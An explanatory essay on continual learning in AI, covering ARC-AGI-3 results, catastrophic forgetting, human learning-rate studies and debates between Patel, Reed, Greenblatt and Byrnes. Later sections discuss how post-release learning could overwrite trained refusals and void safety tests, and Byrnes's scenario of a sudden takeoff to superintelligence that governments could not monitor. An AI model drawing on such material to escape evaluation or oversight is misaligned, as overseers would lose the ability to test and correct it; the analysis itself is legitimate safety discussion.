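When the context window is full, the software can delete the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). A summary leaves out some details. Patel (2025) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often reversed an improvement he had reached with its help, because the summary omitted the reason for the change. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, so that the model reads it before making further changes.

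Notes like this can outlast a session if the system saves them in a file or database. In a later session, the software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and chat assistants use something similar to remember facts about their users. It fails when the search finds the wrong note, or when nobody can put the skill into words.

Developers can also continue training the model on examples of the new task. The lesson then takes up no room in the context, but the training can overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two parameters is enough to show how. Suppose its output is

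output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and both parameters start at 1. For task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the model gets. For task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Training on B alone raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because *w*₂ has no effect on B. The model now answers B correctly but gives 4 for A. Yet *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of A and B would find those values.

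Mixing old examples with new ones also helps in large models. Developers can continue training a model with some older data mixed in, as one reader of Transformer pointed out, so Transformer exaggerates when it says they have to retrain the model on everything it has already learned.

Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the old model exactly, but an addition this small works better for modest adjustments than for large new skills.

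### Networks that change as they run

Google Research has tried to build memory into the network. In its Titans design, published in December 2024, a small memory module updates its parameters whenever it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, uses layers that change at different speeds, so the fast layers take in new information immediately while the slow ones preserve what the model has already learned.

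To test Nested Learning, the researchers built a model called HOPE, in versions with 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and compared it with standard language models. Transformer reports that HOPE did better on several benchmarks and forgot less. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The tests did not check whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings, and people still had to prepare its training data.

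HOPE is also very small. Outsiders estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion parameters, which would make it roughly 800 to 1,300 times as large. Some evidence suggests that forgetting gets worse in larger models, so a remedy that works at HOPE's size may not be enough for a commercial model. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his results were sufficient for continual learning.

### How ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people

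The evidence about adapting within a session is much stronger. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, consists of 135 small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

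Ten members of the public tried each game. The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people finished each one.

Scores depend on how many actions a system takes. Thinking costs nothing. For a finished level, the formula is

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *a* is the system's number of actions and *h* is the median number among people who finished the level on their first encounter with the game. (The Foundation's paper prints the formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the version above.) A system that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The square is there to penalise systems that blindly try everything.

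The game score is an average of the level scores in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a system matches people on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the third, which earns a quarter of full credit, and fails the fourth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 25%. A cap also prevents very fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones.

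*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, which are close but not the same. Suppose a person and a model each spend 10 actions working out a level, but the person then takes 25 to complete it and the model takes 20. The model scores higher because it planned a shorter route, although it learned no faster.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

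When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was well below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% against the Foundation's original, stricter human baseline, the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the rules revised in April, it scored 0.50%, the highest of the launch models.

In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's next leading model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own way of managing context.

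| Model | Test software | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's context management | Semi-private | 99.9% |

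The semi-private games are harder than the public ones, and developers cannot see them in advance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a comparison that many news outlets, including TNW, made between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same software, Astra scored 62.7%.

In one run with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

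In the newest results, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December, again with a special test setup.

### Did the model do the learning?

The software's large effect makes it unclear how much of the performance comes from the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time from only a record of past moves and its own brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames.

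OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The human average is well below 100% because unfinished levels count as zero, while the baseline includes only people who finished.

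These settings contain no hints about any game. They let the model remember its own thoughts, which human players could also do, so most of Astra's gain from them is better seen as memory than as outside help. With this memory, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with its best score of 62.7% without the memory. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

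Software that contains a strategy for the games can raise a model's score, but the programmers have then done part of the learning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game by itself and 97.1% with software hand-built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that the main obstacle is seeing the game rather than planning. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a maze game in several formats. With the grid as raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description of the layout, and 6 when it could also write code. People needed about 10. But he ran each format only once, and the Foundation concluded from the Duke result that perception was not the limit. Sol's score tripled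 while it still received every frame as text, so memory clearly matters a great deal, though better perception might also help.

Earlier training is harder to rule out. The Foundation believes developers had trained leading models on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not, before the models took the first two versions of the test. In one of those tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the grid's numbers into ARC's colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons for Opus 5's jump, and reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

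The Foundation's contest shows how well specially built systems can perform. Entries have to run without internet access on a single graphics processor. According to Banwait, the first milestone winner scored 1.21 and his own system later scored 16.53. Tufa Labs, which had built that first winner, won the contest in December with 72.56%, Faisal reports. People had months to design these systems for this kind of game, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would learn anything else.

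Astra cannot have memorised the rules of games it had never seen, and its notes show how it worked them out. In one game it listed which cell to click to rotate a part and which to click to lengthen one, then planned the moves in order. This is real learning within a session, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra benefited from practice on similar puzzles, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly it would learn bookkeeping. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

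### Is a single session the fair comparison?

If pretraining stands in for evolution and upbringing, the fairest way to compare a model's learning with a person's is to start counting when both meet a new task. When an adult learns a card game in ten minutes, we don't add their 30 years of earlier experience to the total. By this standard, we should compare in-context learning with human learning, and Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games from less experience than people did.

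This comparison is reasonable for sample efficiency, but it leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The comparison also leaves out learning across games. The testers tried about nine games in 90 minutes and could carry a useful habit from one to the next, whereas a model with frozen parameters starts each game with the same abilities unless someone gives it notes from the last one.

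### Patel and his critics

Patel thinks this inability to accumulate experience is a main reason companies cannot use AI as they use employees. In June 2025, after more than a hundred hours of building AI tools for his podcast, he rated the models 5/10 at simple language tasks such as tidying transcripts. They improved as he corrected them during a session, but lost what they had learned when it ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting.

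Patel compared correcting an AI system to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. No student would learn to play that way. He predicted that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

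Mowshowitz answers that the saxophone teacher has more options than Patel allows. The instructions can be millions of words long, the student can use tools, and the teacher can bring back the same student in the same state as often as necessary. For Patel's writing tasks, he would start each session with a collection of past corrections. He also points out that companies spend years training people but have invested very little in training an AI system for a particular job.

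The publication Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from more useful work. He expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a new method. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a weaker claim in August 2025, saying there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems".

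Two replies to Patel's essay take positions in between. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028. He expects developers to begin with something clumsy, such as retraining the model every week on data from its work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks reinforcement learning could work much like the way people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he sees these as differences of degree. He also thinks it very plausible that better continual learning will come from building on in-context learning.

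Patel doubted that a text summary could preserve what a system had learned in fields other than programming. The ARC-AGI-3 results favor his critics on this point, because Astra played unfamiliar games almost perfectly using summaries and its retained reasoning. But a game's rules fit into a few lines, and a player who follows them wins, while an editor's sense of what will interest an audience is much harder to write down. A better test of Patel's claim would be to give a model and a new employee the same job for six months, with the same feedback, and compare how much each improved.

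The products companies describe mostly rely on context and notes. By July 2026, OpenAI was using retained reasoning and compaction in both ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. Claude stores information from past chats in a separate database. Google lets business customers fine-tune Gemini with LoRA, which changes how the model behaves, but the customer has to start the training. None of these features requires a model to change its own parameters as it works.

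### Safety tests made before release

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they release it. If its parameters then stay frozen, people use the same model that the developers tested. But the test results also depend on the software around the model. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 98.0% with OpenAI's context management. Evaluators could underestimate a model's hacking ability just as badly if they test it with less memory than its users will give it.

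Notes that persist between sessions are another problem, because a system may behave differently after collecting them for a year. Evaluators can address part of this by testing systems with long histories, and a company can read the notes and delete any that turn out to be harmful.

Changes to the parameters are more serious. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", Transformer reports. Refusing to help with a dangerous request is a trained behaviour, so new training can overwrite it. Malicious users could try to cause this, and ordinary users could do it by accident.

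Developers could retest the model after every update, but only if testing kept pace. If they updated it every week, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, and a full set of tests took three weeks, each result would apply to a model that was three updates old. They could hold back each update until it passed, but this would delay everything the model learned by three weeks. A company that gave every customer a separately learning copy would have to test each copy. Liu adds that when several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

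## Is fast learning enough for general capability?

A system that learned on the job as efficiently as a person would still need experience to learn from. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that for most kinds of work this experience does not exist in any form an AI company could use, so better learning alone would not make a system generally capable.

Reed is answering people who expect AI systems to take over AI research and quickly improve themselves into superintelligence inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. He thinks that isolated systems would raise their benchmark scores without becoming much better at real work. He warns readers that his claims are "bombastic" and admits that some are guesses.

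### Practice, data and simulation

Reed's first premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He points out that models are uneven, and that one can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI developers. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week building each task to correct a single observed failure. If reinforcement learning transferred widely from one skill to another, Reed would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now.

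This is evidence about current training methods, and a more efficient learner might need far less practice. Four months after the essay appeared, GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games almost perfectly, although earlier practice on similar puzzles may have helped.

The second premise is that companies lack the data their models would need for practice. Most text about a job describes it or gives advice, but doesn't record the steps of doing it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work itself. Reed gives the example of Dominion, a board game with plenty of strategy advice online, which Claude writes about persuasively but isn't great at playing. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and says there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second big round of investment).

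The third premise is that sample efficiency cannot make up for data that does not exist, because a learner that gets a thousand times as much from each example still gets nothing from zero examples. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to program as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

But a learner rarely starts with no relevant data. A founder who has never closed a Series B can still close one, using what she knows about contracts, persuasion and her own business. A better learner would get more out of such related experience, but it still could not work out from general knowledge what a particular investor will accept on a given day.

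The fourth premise is that simulations cannot fill the gap. One reason is that systems in a data centre could not tell whether they were improving at a task they had no access to. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. The other reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that information about what people want appears only when they make choices, so nobody can put it into a simulation beforehand. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his plans are useless within minutes because the game never goes as he expected.

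Simulated practice works very well when the rules are known. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The objection applies to work whose rules nobody can write down, such as diplomacy. Even there, the lack of simulated practice mainly limits what a system can do at first. A fast learner might lose its first game of Twilight Imperium, but it would need fewer games to become good than a slow learner would.

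Reed concludes that AI companies will get the data they need only by deploying their systems throughout the economy or by recreating parts of it. For example, they could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors.

He also considers whether automated researchers could perfect a continual learning algorithm in the data centre and then release it to learn everything else. He doubts this, because they would need a varied set of real problems to find the best algorithm, as evolution had. Evolution is a poor example for his case, though. As Byrnes pointed out, people learned to build rockets even though the brain evolved on problems with no obvious connection to them. Developers can already test learning algorithms on programming, mathematics, languages and thousands of games, but they don't know whether the algorithm that did best on these would also be the best at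 learning to negotiate. A participant in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* noted that good tests of such transfer are hard to build, because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on.

The essay is therefore a good argument against a system that can already do everything when it is deployed, but a much weaker one against Sutskever's student, who is supposed to learn each job by doing it.

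### How many trials does a learner need?

Even on the job, a system can't learn faster than the job supplies evidence. Suppose an AI salesperson whose usual pitch succeeds with 50% of customers is testing whether a new pitch succeeds with 55%. The customers decide independently, and the system observes only whether each one buys.

By the usual standards of research, its test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of trials needed is then roughly

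*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where *p* is the success rate of the new pitch, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. With *p* = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.4. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780 trials. Smaller improvements need far more:

| Success rate of new pitch | Trials needed to tell it from 50% |
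|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 75% | 29 |

If the system did not know the old pitch's success rate either, it would need nearly 1,600 customers for each pitch.

More intelligence does not make it easier to distinguish 50 sales in 100 attempts from 55. The system can reduce the number of trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear enough. If the new pitch really succeeds 55% of the time, it would need roughly 500 trials on average, with about the same error rates.

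At five pitches a week, 780 trials take three years. A hundred copies working in parallel could finish in under two weeks, but they would still need 780 customers. Some trials are also too expensive to repeat that often. A company can afford hundreds of failed sales pitches, but no town can afford to build 780 bridges to compare two designs. In the Asterisk discussion, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that the cost of errors explains much of why AI agents work well in some areas and not in others.

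Reinforcement learning often has to rely on results as uninformative as these. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* identifies information efficiency as a key difference between reinforcement learning and pretraining, where a model can learn from every token. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took hours.

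### Better experiments and stronger priors

A better learner can often avoid needing 780 trials by asking a better question. Suppose the new pitch differs from the old one only in promising faster delivery, which matters to one customer in five. It raises the success rate with those customers from 50% to 75% and has no effect on the rest, so the overall rate is

0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%

A salesperson who tries the pitch on every customer needs 780 customers to detect the improvement. One who guesses that delivery is what matters, and tries the pitch only on customers with urgent deadlines, needs only 29 customers. The second salesperson would also understand why the pitch works, and so when to use it.

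Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose the system has narrowed the true rate to either 50% or 55%, and needs to be 95% confident that it is 55%. If the rate really is 55%, each trial multiplies the odds on 55% by about 1.005 on average. Starting from even odds, the system needs about 590 trials. If experience with similar pitches has already made it 90% confident in 55%, it needs about 150. If experience has misled it and it starts only 10% confident, it needs about 1,030. Strong priors speed up learning only when they are mostly right, as the No Free Lunch theorem also implies.

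So the figure of 780 applies to one experiment by a learner with no useful prior knowledge. A superhuman learner could need far fewer trials in many jobs, especially if it could see why each attempt failed. Its advantage would be smaller where causes are hidden and each result is mostly luck.

### Knowledge makes learning faster

The salesperson who tested the pitch on customers with deadlines had to know something about customers first. Prior knowledge also matters in car repair. Suppose a car won't start because of one of 64 possible faults. A novice who checks them one at a time needs about 32 checks on average. A mechanic whose tests each rule out half of the remaining faults needs six tests. A mechanic who also knows that, on this model in winter, the fault is always one of four needs only two.

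A mechanic can find a fault quickly by choosing tests that rule out half the possible faults, but only if he knows which faults cause which symptoms. Each repair can add to this knowledge and make the next fault quicker to find. Learning ability therefore consists partly of present capability. A system that knew medicine and statistics would learn epidemiology faster than an otherwise identical system that knew neither.

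Prior knowledge complicates a learning-based definition. Chollet's measure gives less credit for skill that comes from priors, which makes sense for comparing learning algorithms. But an employer who wants to know how soon a system will master a new job should count everything it knows. Sutskever's student starts out knowing little, so it might learn its first profession fairly slowly and its tenth much faster.

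### Do some students learn faster than others?

Evidence from education suggests that a head start can matter more than learning speed. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho et al., 2023) analysed 1.3 million observations, drawn from 27 datasets, of nearly 7,000 students using online practice systems. The students ranged from elementary school to college and were studying mathematics, science and languages. Each problem tested one skill, and students received instruction when they made mistakes.

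The researchers fitted a straight line for each student:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier practice opportunities

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The left side is the log odds, which is zero when *p* is 50%. Students in the lower half started at about 55% correct and those in the upper half at about 75%. Their learning rates were much more alike, typically about 0.1 log odds per opportunity, or 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

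Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, restate the result as the amount of practice needed to reach 80% accuracy:

| Compared on | Student at the 25th percentile | Student at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 13 opportunities | 4 opportunities |
| Learning rate | 8 opportunities | 7 opportunities |

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern in data from over 15,000 students of a mathematics tutoring program, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* also reports this pattern, using more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' starting knowledge varied widely, but their learning rates were nearly independent of their preparation in mathematics.

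Students' learning rates vary more than the word "astonishing" suggests. The typical rate was 0.09, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.018. If those percentiles are equally far from the typical rate, a student at the 75th learns about 22% faster than one at the 25th. The faster student needs only one fewer practice opportunity on a single skill, but the difference could add up over years of school.

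Lee and colleagues also show that the estimate depends on which practice attempts are counted. Learning usually slows as students approach mastery, so a line fitted to someone's first five attempts tends to be steeper than one fitted to 300. In one online college course, students made a median of 5 attempts per skill and a maximum of 326. When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across 20 datasets, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. They don't claim that students really differ this much, and they consider the question open.

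An even more important problem here, which Skycak raises in *Critique of Paper*, is that the learning rate leaves out whatever the students learned from lectures or readings before they practised. If one student understands most of a lecture and another understands little of it, the first appears to start at a higher level. Part of the large difference in starting level could therefore be a difference in learning speed.

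The students also had favourable conditions for learning. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Carvalho points out that they were answering questions and getting immediate feedback. Koedinger concludes that achievement gaps come from differences in opportunities to learn, but the data don't fully support this if a student's starting level partly reflects how quickly they learned from the lecture.

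The study supports the idea that, among learners of roughly the same kind, those who are ahead often started ahead, but it can't show how fast a very different learner could be. All the students had human brains, so comparing them is a little like comparing copies of one AI system after different training. A new learning algorithm might improve ten times as fast. The skills were also small and well defined, and students didn't have to decide what was worth learning.

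### What research on expertise says about learning quickly

Many jobs provide much worse feedback than a tutoring program. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) reviews research on human experts to estimate how quickly an AI system could acquire superhuman skill. Experts use mental representations to judge what matters in a situation and what is likely to happen next. An experienced firefighter often recognises a type of fire and knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar rescue, he might imagine different ways of attaching a harness and reject those that would injure the person. Experts also learn from these representations what good performance feels like, so they can notice their own mistakes and keep improving.

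People develop such representations by practicing with feedback, without which they may just repeat the same mistakes. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Forecasters do the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether it rained, but intelligence analysts get a different problem each time and may never find out who was right.

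The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein added that the field has to be predictable. In their view, nobody can develop reliable intuition about the future price of individual shares, because the clues have no stable relationship to the outcome. Faster learning would not help in such a field. An AI system might do much better than people in predictable fields where feedback is poor. For instance, it could follow up thousands of parole decisions, while an individual officer hears about only a few.

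Even in predictable fields, prediction has limits. Suppose small errors in a weather model double every two days. Halving the initial error then extends useful forecasts by only two days, and extending them by ten days requires an initial error 32 times smaller. A better learner could build a better model, but it would still need many more measurements.

Sotala nevertheless thinks people are probably far from these limits. His best example is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects, but they predicted events more accurately than intelligence analysts with access to classified data. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than other volunteers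 were about events 100 days away.

This is good evidence against the strictest version of Reed's first premise, because general reasoning let people outperform specialists without years of practice in each subject. But the superforecasters did practise forecasting, and the tournament scored their predictions. They also only had to judge the probability of events such as a war, which is easier than preventing one.

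Sotala concludes that AI could plausibly become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks, by which he means only that he found no proof it must take longer. The research he reviews gives no reason to expect such speed in work where each result takes months.

### Weaknesses that faster learning might not fix

A system could also learn quickly and still do a job badly because it reasons poorly or loses track of what it is doing. In a comment under Patel's June 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that something other than poor learning on the job holds AI back on many useful tasks, and in his opinion on most. His example was programming without supervision, where models at the time could not match people who had three hours for a task. He thought this was usually because the models were bad at acting independently or were confused. He accepted that learning might be the main obstacle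 in Patel's podcast work.

The example is persuasive because a person can learn little about a job in three hours either. If a model does worse than a person in that time, slow learning on the job is unlikely to be the main reason. Programming agents have since improved a great deal, even though companies still generally freeze the agents' parameters during use. This also suggests that learning on the job was not the main obstacle for tasks of that length.

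A reader who replied to Greenblatt suspected that short programming tests favour systems without long-term memory, so longer tasks may be different. An engineer may fix a bug in an hour, but only because she has spent months getting to know the software. Better memory would help with this kind of work, and also with playing Pokémon, where the reader noted that Claude got stuck in loops and had to relearn the same things dozens of times.

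Another reader of Patel's essay described a failure that looks more like poor reasoning. He asked o3, an OpenAI model, to rewrite a chapter of a Latin textbook so that it prepared students to read Pliny instead of Caesar. The model didn't understand why the author had arranged the chapter that way, and it misjudged which words needed explaining and how often to repeat them. Remembering the chapter for longer would not have helped, since the model already had the full text available.

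Patel wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence. Greenblatt replied that most people consider learning on the job a part of intelligence. He distinguishes the ability to solve problems with quick feedback, as in an IQ test, from the ability to improve when feedback is slow. The two abilities are correlated in people, but AI systems are relatively worse at the second.

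A sufficiently good learner might overcome poor reasoning through practice, but it would have to recognise when its reasoning had gone wrong. Greenblatt finds models weaker than people at this. If o3 could not tell what was wrong with its Latin chapter, writing a hundred more would have taught it little unless a teacher marked them.

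## Would a more efficient learning algorithm cause a sudden takeoff?

Byrnes expects somebody to find a learning algorithm without those weaknesses. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes a small group of researchers taking it from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, with far less computing power than companies now use. People in the field call such a jump "foom". He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to improve smoothly into superintelligence.

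### Byrnes's model

Byrnes argues that because human brains let people found companies and build rockets without help from a cleverer species, an algorithm that can do these things must exist. He thinks the important part is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out almost blank. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and no simulation built on those theories can do what a cortex does. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack.

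The second step is that such a system would need little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system of this kind and train it from scratch. He also expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together perform roughly 10^16 operations a second at full speed, would finish in about 23 days. That is close to Byrnes's own estimate of a couple of weeks.

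Third, he thinks very little research separates the first impressive result from superintelligence. Language models imitate human text, which quickly brings them near human level but helps less beyond it. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess, and anything that could stop it from passing people would probably have stopped it much earlier. Once it worked, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes challenges critics to name a bottleneck that would allow such a system to do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If developers got stuck, they could look for the missing trick in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

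If little research is needed between the two thresholds, little time would separate them, and at the extreme a single training run might pass both in the same week. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would be so low that the system would improve quickly without any increase in optimization power. Recursive self-improvement could follow, but it would only shorten a period that was already short. The main difference from the older scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is that this takeoff doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. According to a comment under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, his model needs an AI slightly smarter than people to start a cycle of self-improvement.

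Byrnes does not hold all his numbers equally firmly.

| Quantity | Byrnes's figure | Support he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for human-level AI | One gaming graphics card | Calls it a guess and does not defend it in the essay |
| Research from first impressive result to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years | Says "I dunno", but argues for it at length |
| Time over the same stretch | 0–2 years | Says "I dunno", but derives it from the research estimate |
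| Time until someone finds the algorithm | 5–25 years | Says nobody knows, and gives brief reasons |

Byrnes says that in the scenario *AI 2027*, people and AI systems put in millions of person-years over the stretch that he thinks would take at most 30.

The guess about the graphics card affects who could do the research more than how fast the research would go. If the algorithm needed 10,000 times as much computation as Byrnes estimates, or 2 × 10^26 operations, the research might still be quick, but only large companies could do it. If his estimate is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it, and he doubts that governments could monitor them.

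### The stockpile of data and computing power

An efficient learner would also arrive in a world that had spent years collecting resources for inefficient ones. Companies already have training sets of about 20 trillion tokens. At Patel's estimate of 200 million tokens by adulthood, that is

20 trillion / 200 million = 100,000 lifetimes of reading

A system that learned as much from each token as a person does, and forgot little, could in principle read all the available text before its release.

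Computing power would run out before the text did. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's June 2025 essay, estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore cover about 330 lifetimes, while reading the whole stockpile of text would take 300 times as much computation. But 330 lifetimes is still a great deal of study for one mind, and Greenblatt presumed that human-level sample efficiency at 10^26 operations would give "very superhuman AIs".

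Greenblatt's argument needs the algorithm to be efficient with computation as well as data. If it learned from as few examples as a person but used 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, one lifetime of learning would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The same training run would then cover a third of a lifetime. Greenblatt noted that the rise to superintelligence might not be so rapid if efficient learning turned out to need a lot of computation.

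The 100,000 lifetimes are also less varied than they sound. A learner gets little more from thousands of articles about the same football match than from ten, and as Reed pointed out, most text about a job does not record the steps of doing it. Even so, the stockpile is a better reason to expect a large jump than the guess about the graphics card, because it applies whether the algorithm needs little compute to run or a moderate amount. The stockpile also gives the companies that own it an advantage over a group in a basement.

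### Why has nobody found it already?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, researchers would probably have found it by now, given the billions of dollars spent on AI. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. Statisticians were also confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

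Byrnes also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had solved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He says that companies might have found a proof if they had spent billions of dollars on it, but that if they had failed, it wouldn't have meant the proof was complicated, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

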